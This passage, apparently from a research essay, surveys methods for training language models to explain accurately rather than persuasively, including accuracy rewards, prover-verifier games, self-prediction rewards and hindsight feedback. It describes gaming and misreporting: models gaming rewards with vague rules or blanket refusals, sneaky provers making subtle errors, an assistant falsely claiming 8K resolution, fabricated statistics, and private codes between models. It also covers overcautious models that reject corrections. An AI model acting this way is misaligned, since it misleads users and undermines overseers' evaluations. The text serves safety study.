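A developer can instead reward the writer for making the reader's beliefs more accurate. This requires claims that the developer knows to be true or false, and a way to score how accurate a belief is.

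A scoring rule does the second job, by turning a stated probability and an outcome into a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which concerns training language models to reason about their own uncertainty, calls a rule proper if the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. The Brier score is a proper rule that measures the squared error. If $b$ is the reader's belief and $t$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the error is $(b - t)^2$. The writer's reward is the amount by which the explanation reduces it:

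$$r = (b_0 - t)^2 - (b_1 - t)^2.$$

Suppose an explanation moves a reader's probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.8. If the claim is true, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04 and the writer's reward is 0.21. If the claim is false, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64 and the reward is -0.39. A reward based on belief shift would be 0.3 in both cases.

A writer could ignore the truth and push every claim equally hard. When a share $p$ of the claims are true, its average reward is

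$$(b_1 - b_0)(2p - b_0 - b_1),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above the midpoint between the reader's two beliefs. For a move from 0.5 to 0.8, more than 65% of the claims must be true. The next table shows what happens when 70% are true and the writer cannot tell which.

| Reader's belief moves from 0.5 to | Claim true | Claim false | Average accuracy reward | Belief-shift reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
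| 0.6 | +0.09 | −0.11 | +0.03 | +0.1 |
| 0.7 | +0.16 | −0.24 | +0.04 | +0.2 |
| 0.8 | +0.21 | −0.39 | +0.03 | +0.3 |
| 0.9 | +0.24 | −0.56 | 0.00 | +0.4 |
| 1.0 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.05 | +0.5 |

The writer does best by leaving the reader 70% confident, the level the evidence warrants. A writer that can tell true claims from false ones does better still by arguing for the true ones and against the false ones. The reward also encourages the writer to focus on readers' mistakes. Moving a reader from 0.9 to 0.2 on a false claim earns 0.77, while persuading a reader who already gives a true claim 0.9 earns at most 0.01.

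Existing methods would need little change. Liu and colleagues already measure a simulated reader's belief after every turn, and they note that rewarding the change in belief favours ending the conversation with a higher belief. A developer could keep their measurements and reward the fall in the belief's squared error instead. None of the persuasion experiments described earlier trained a writer this way, so the case for it is purely mathematical.

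A writer could exploit the accuracy reward by making every claim more believable. If 90% of the training claims were true, raising the probability assigned to each from 0.5 to 0.8 would earn 0.15 on average. The training set therefore needs plenty of false claims, and the writer must not choose which claims to argue. The writer could also use bad arguments for true claims, as the confident wing explanation does.

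Scoring related beliefs would discourage this. The numbers here are invented, and both readers start at 0.5 on both claims.

| Explanation | "Air moves faster over the top" (true) | "The two streams meet at the back edge" (false) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.9, earns +0.24 | 0.9, earns −0.56 | −0.32 |
| Careful | 0.8, earns +0.21 | 0.4, earns +0.09 | +0.30 |

However, the developer has to think of the related claims, and a fabricated statistic may not affect beliefs about any of them, so a penalty for fabrication would still be useful.

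A writer trained against a simulated reader could find phrases that raise or lower that reader's belief without giving reasons. If the writer knows the answers, such phrases would earn nearly the full reward and teach a person nothing. Tests with new readers, preferably people, would expose this.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one of OpenAI's models, the "prover", to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model, the "verifier", could check. Like the accuracy reward, their method penalises the prover more for a wrong answer if it is convincing.

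The prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its sneaky role. When the verifier finds a solution from the helpful role more convincing than average, the prover earns a positive reward if the solution is correct and an equally large negative one if it is wrong. If the solution is no more convincing than average, the reward is −1 whether or not it is correct. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions that include the latest sneaky ones, so the sneaky prover has to make subtler mistakes.

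To measure whether people could follow the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When the model was trained only to get right answers, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. When the model was trained with the verifier, the contractors judged its helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had been much less accurate at maths. Training the model to write for a small verifier had therefore also made its solutions easier for people to judge, which surprised the researchers.

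The model solved about 60% of the problems when trained for clarity as well as right answers, compared with about 80% when trained for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

They also tested a pure persuasiveness reward by training provers only on the verifier's score. They counted an attack as successful if fewer than 20% of the resulting solutions were right. Verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Verifiers ten times larger resisted every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and one with a ten-thousandth of the computation made training unstable, though better settings might have fixed either problem.

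The method needs a known correct answer to every training problem. It checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number counts as correct. It can also fail if the two roles drift into different styles, because the verifier can then identify the sneaky prover without checking any maths. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened with another version of the reward. The method also produces a model skilled at making subtle errors. The contractors seemed to get worse at catching sneaky solutions over the rounds, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

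Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. They train one, the solver, only to get right answers. They train the other, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and it loses reward if a wrong solution comes out more convincing than average, so training favors rewrites that make the solver's mistakes easy to see.

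| Model | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed. The comparison with the ordinary game may overstate the new method's advantage, because the prover in that game could not reason privately before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say may also have contributed to its low accuracy. The solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation could also be clear and informative without faithfully describing how the solver reached its answer.

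### Explanations that predict the model's behaviour

Some explanations are about the model itself, such as which requests it will refuse. The developer can check these against what the model does, without needing facts about the outside world. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour predicts that behaviour.

To train Llama 3.1 8B, Pres and colleagues had it write a rule for each category of request and, separately, answer requests in that category. A jury of language models scored how well the answers fitted the rule. In explanation training, one version of this method, only the rules change, so the model learns to describe what it already does. Before training, the model wrote that it would not respond to requests that involved discrimination, but then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

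To test the new rules, the researchers had another model, Gemini, write requests that Llama should refuse according to its own rule. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. It complied with about 99% of the requests that its rule said it would accept. Gemini also predicted Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rules. The measure was

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with rule} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

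If Gemini were right 60% of the time without a rule and 92% with it, the gain would be 0.8, because the rule would have removed 80% of the errors. The actual gain was −0.09 for the untrained model, whose rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse than no rule, and it rose to 0.81 with training.

A simpler experiment used a proper scoring rule. The model first learned to produce series of coin flips with hidden biases. It then had to state each coin's bias, and its reward was the log-likelihood of its own flips under the bias it stated. On coins left out of this training, its statements accounted for 64% of the variation in its behaviour, up from 24%.

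The obvious way to game this reward is to be vague. Models often ended up saying they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any response. A model can also game the reward by refusing everything and saying so. Pres and colleagues required each rule to state what the model would produce, what it would not, and under what conditions. They also gave the jurors conflicting ethical theories, so that a vague rule would make them disagree, and penalised needless refusals when training the model's behaviour.

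These fixes work only if the training requests include both cases where a rule applies and cases where it doesn't. Qwen3 8B, a more permissive model, refused so rarely that a vague rule about its refusals could score as well as a precise one. Rare behaviours can also escape notice. A rule that predicts refusals may not describe what causes them, so this reward captures only part of faithfulness. Ferreira and colleagues' method of removing a cue and checking whether the answer changes gives more direct evidence of cause.

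### Explanations that help a rater

An explanation can also earn its reward by helping someone else make a judgement. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, a study from Apple, trained two small models to work together. An explainer comments on a text or an image, and a rater reads the comments and predicts the rating that a person gave. The explainer's reward is

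$$r = \log \pi_{\text{rater}}(\text{human rating} \mid \text{input},\ \text{output},\ \text{explanation}),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the rater gives to the person's actual rating. This is also a proper scoring rule. It punishes misplaced certainty more severely than the Brier score does, because the loss has no limit as the probability approaches zero.

The table shows rank correlations with human ratings. The first column is for the explainer when it had been trained only to imitate a larger model's comments, and the second is for the explainer when it had also been trained on the reward.

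| What people rated | Imitation only | With reward | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.464 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Success of attempts to elicit harmful instructions | 0.665 | 0.709 | 0.638 |
| Enjoyment of books | 0.251 | 0.346 | 0.205 |
| Quality of generated images | 0.287 | 0.315 | 0.261 |

The reward improved all four, most clearly for books. But better predictions by the rater do not show that a person would learn anything from the explanations. Ghari and colleagues had another model judge whether explanations of the first three kinds were useful. It accepted between 84.6% and 99.9% of them, about the same as before the reward. The test was lenient, since the judge still accepted 84.6% of the book explanations after parts of them were replaced with generic remarks.

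The method treats people's ratings as the ground truth, but those ratings may be wrong. If people had approved convincing mistakes, the explainer would be rewarded for helping the rater model approve them too. A developer could avoid this by replacing the ratings with verified answers, which would turn the method into a version of the accuracy reward. The two models could also develop a private code in which a harmless phrase means "four out of five". This risk is real because Ghari and colleagues trained the rater further on the explainer's comments. Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations worked in a similar way.

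### Feedback after the consequences

A customer who has just heard good news about a television cannot yet know whether the news is true. In *RLHS*, an earlier paper by the researchers who led the *Machine Bullshit* study, customers give feedback only after they have seen what happened next (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

One study simulates a shop where a customer asks an assistant about three products, decides whether to buy one, and rates the assistant only after learning what the purchase was like. Language models play the customer and simulate the outcome. The researchers also calculate the customer's true benefit, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If the product is suitable, the benefit is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough gives 0.8.

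When customers gave feedback immediately, training raised their satisfaction, but their true benefit fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two products offered 8K resolution. When customers gave feedback after the outcome, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the assistant said that no product met the requirement. Training on this later feedback also increased both in an online study with people. Training on later feedback in the shop improved truthfulness on general questions too, while training on immediate feedback made answers less truthful.

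Showing the rater the outcome raises $w$, the chance in the earlier approval formula that the rater can check the answer. This works because the simulation of what happens next does not include the assistant's conversation, so a persuasive claim cannot change the product that arrives. Liang and colleagues show in theory that showing the outcome helps even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate, because the assistant cannot influence the simulation's errors.

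The method needs real or realistically simulated outcomes, and raters who can see them. A customer who learns only about the product they bought won't discover that a cheaper one would also have been suitable, so an assistant could still steer people to expensive products. It could also give advice whose harm appears after the rating, or lower the customer's expectations so that a poor outcome seems acceptable. Raters still remember the conversation, so the assistant's charm could affect their ratings. Many explanations never produce an outcome to rate, because people don't act on them. For example, few people who believe the wrong explanation of how wings work will design an aeroplane.

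### Training readers to judge what they read

All the methods so far change how developers reward the writer. If the reader is a model, developers can also train it to accept good arguments and reject bad ones, which would make a belief-shift reward much safer.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at every turn. They scored each reply by counting the right answers in it and in everything that followed. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, which sometimes resisted the other model's persuasion and sometimes accepted it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

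| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a right correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| To accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| To resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| To do both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion made it reject nearly every correction. It also did not help the model keep right answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Asking "Are you sure?" cut the untrained model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%, but had almost no effect after balanced training.

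*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and about safety. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question, then received three rounds of misleading arguments if its answer was right or three rounds of correction if it was wrong.

| Questions | Training | Still right after misleading arguments | Mistakes corrected |
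|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Knowledge | To resist only | 34.1% | 14.4% |
| Knowledge | Balanced | 9.9% | 89.4% |
| Safety | None | 4.2% | 71.7% |
| Safety | To resist only | 89.4% | 1.2% |
| Safety | Balanced | 76.5% | 70.3% |

The percentages for misleading arguments are shares of all questions, and the balanced model started with the right answer to only 37.5% of the knowledge questions. It therefore kept about a quarter of those right answers, compared with 86% on safety. A prompt telling the untrained model to be cautious helped much less, raising the percentages for misleading arguments from 1.3% to 2.0% and from 4.2% to 13.7%.

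The trained readers may do worse on knowledge questions because they have less of the relevant knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether one of their trained models changed its answer depended almost entirely on the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. That is a sensible rule, but it protects the reader only against falsehoods that the reader rates as improbable. A writer trained against such a reader would learn to make its false claims plausible, and some will be plausible even without that training.

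Both methods need questions with known answers. A reader that stays fixed while the writer trains will probably also have weaknesses that the writer can find. Developers could alternate between training the writer and training the reader, as the prover-verifier game does. Debate addresses the same problem by giving the reader an opponent's objections.

### Questions that nobody can check

Many important questions have no answer that a developer can look up. Suppose a developer wants a model to improve at moral philosophy and asks philosophers to grade its arguments. The model will learn to write arguments that persuade philosophers, but those arguments may not be correct.

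One proposal is to include some questions with provable answers in the training. The model earns a reward when raters approve its answer, but it gets a penalty if the answer they approve is provably wrong. The aim is for the model to become good at arguing for correct conclusions and bad at arguing for incorrect ones, and for this to carry over to questions where nobody can tell which conclusions are correct.

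A simple calculation shows how strong the penalty must be. Suppose a convincing false answer earns 1 on a question that nobody can check and $-\lambda$ on one that somebody can, and that a share $q$ of the training questions are checkable. If the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, false answers stop paying when

$$\lambda > \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The penalty must be more than four times the reward if 20% of the questions are checkable, and more than 49 times the reward if only 2% are. But no penalty is large enough if the model can distinguish the checkable questions from the rest. Algebra is easy to tell apart from ethics, for example, so the model can give honest explanations in algebra and merely persuasive ones in ethics. A model might also avoid the penalty by writing unconvincing arguments when it detects that its answer is provably wrong, while remaining just as able to mislead people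 on other questions.

The proposal therefore depends on whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over to questions that can't be checked. Training in the simulated shop made a model more truthful on general questions, and the penalty that Wei and colleagues used in the courtroom also reduced misaligned strategies when the model sold houses or gave nutrition advice. But when the reward had no penalty, the fabrication it taught spread to the same two tasks, so dishonesty can carry over too. All these tests used questions with known answers, because the researchers could not otherwise have measured the results.

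Developers can test whether honesty carries over to questions nobody can check by choosing a subject with known answers, such as history, and not using those answers in training. If raters approve more false answers about history after training, the honesty has not carried over. Forecasts offer another test because they can be checked only after the model has argued for them. Neither test would show what happens with moral questions, whose answers may never be known.
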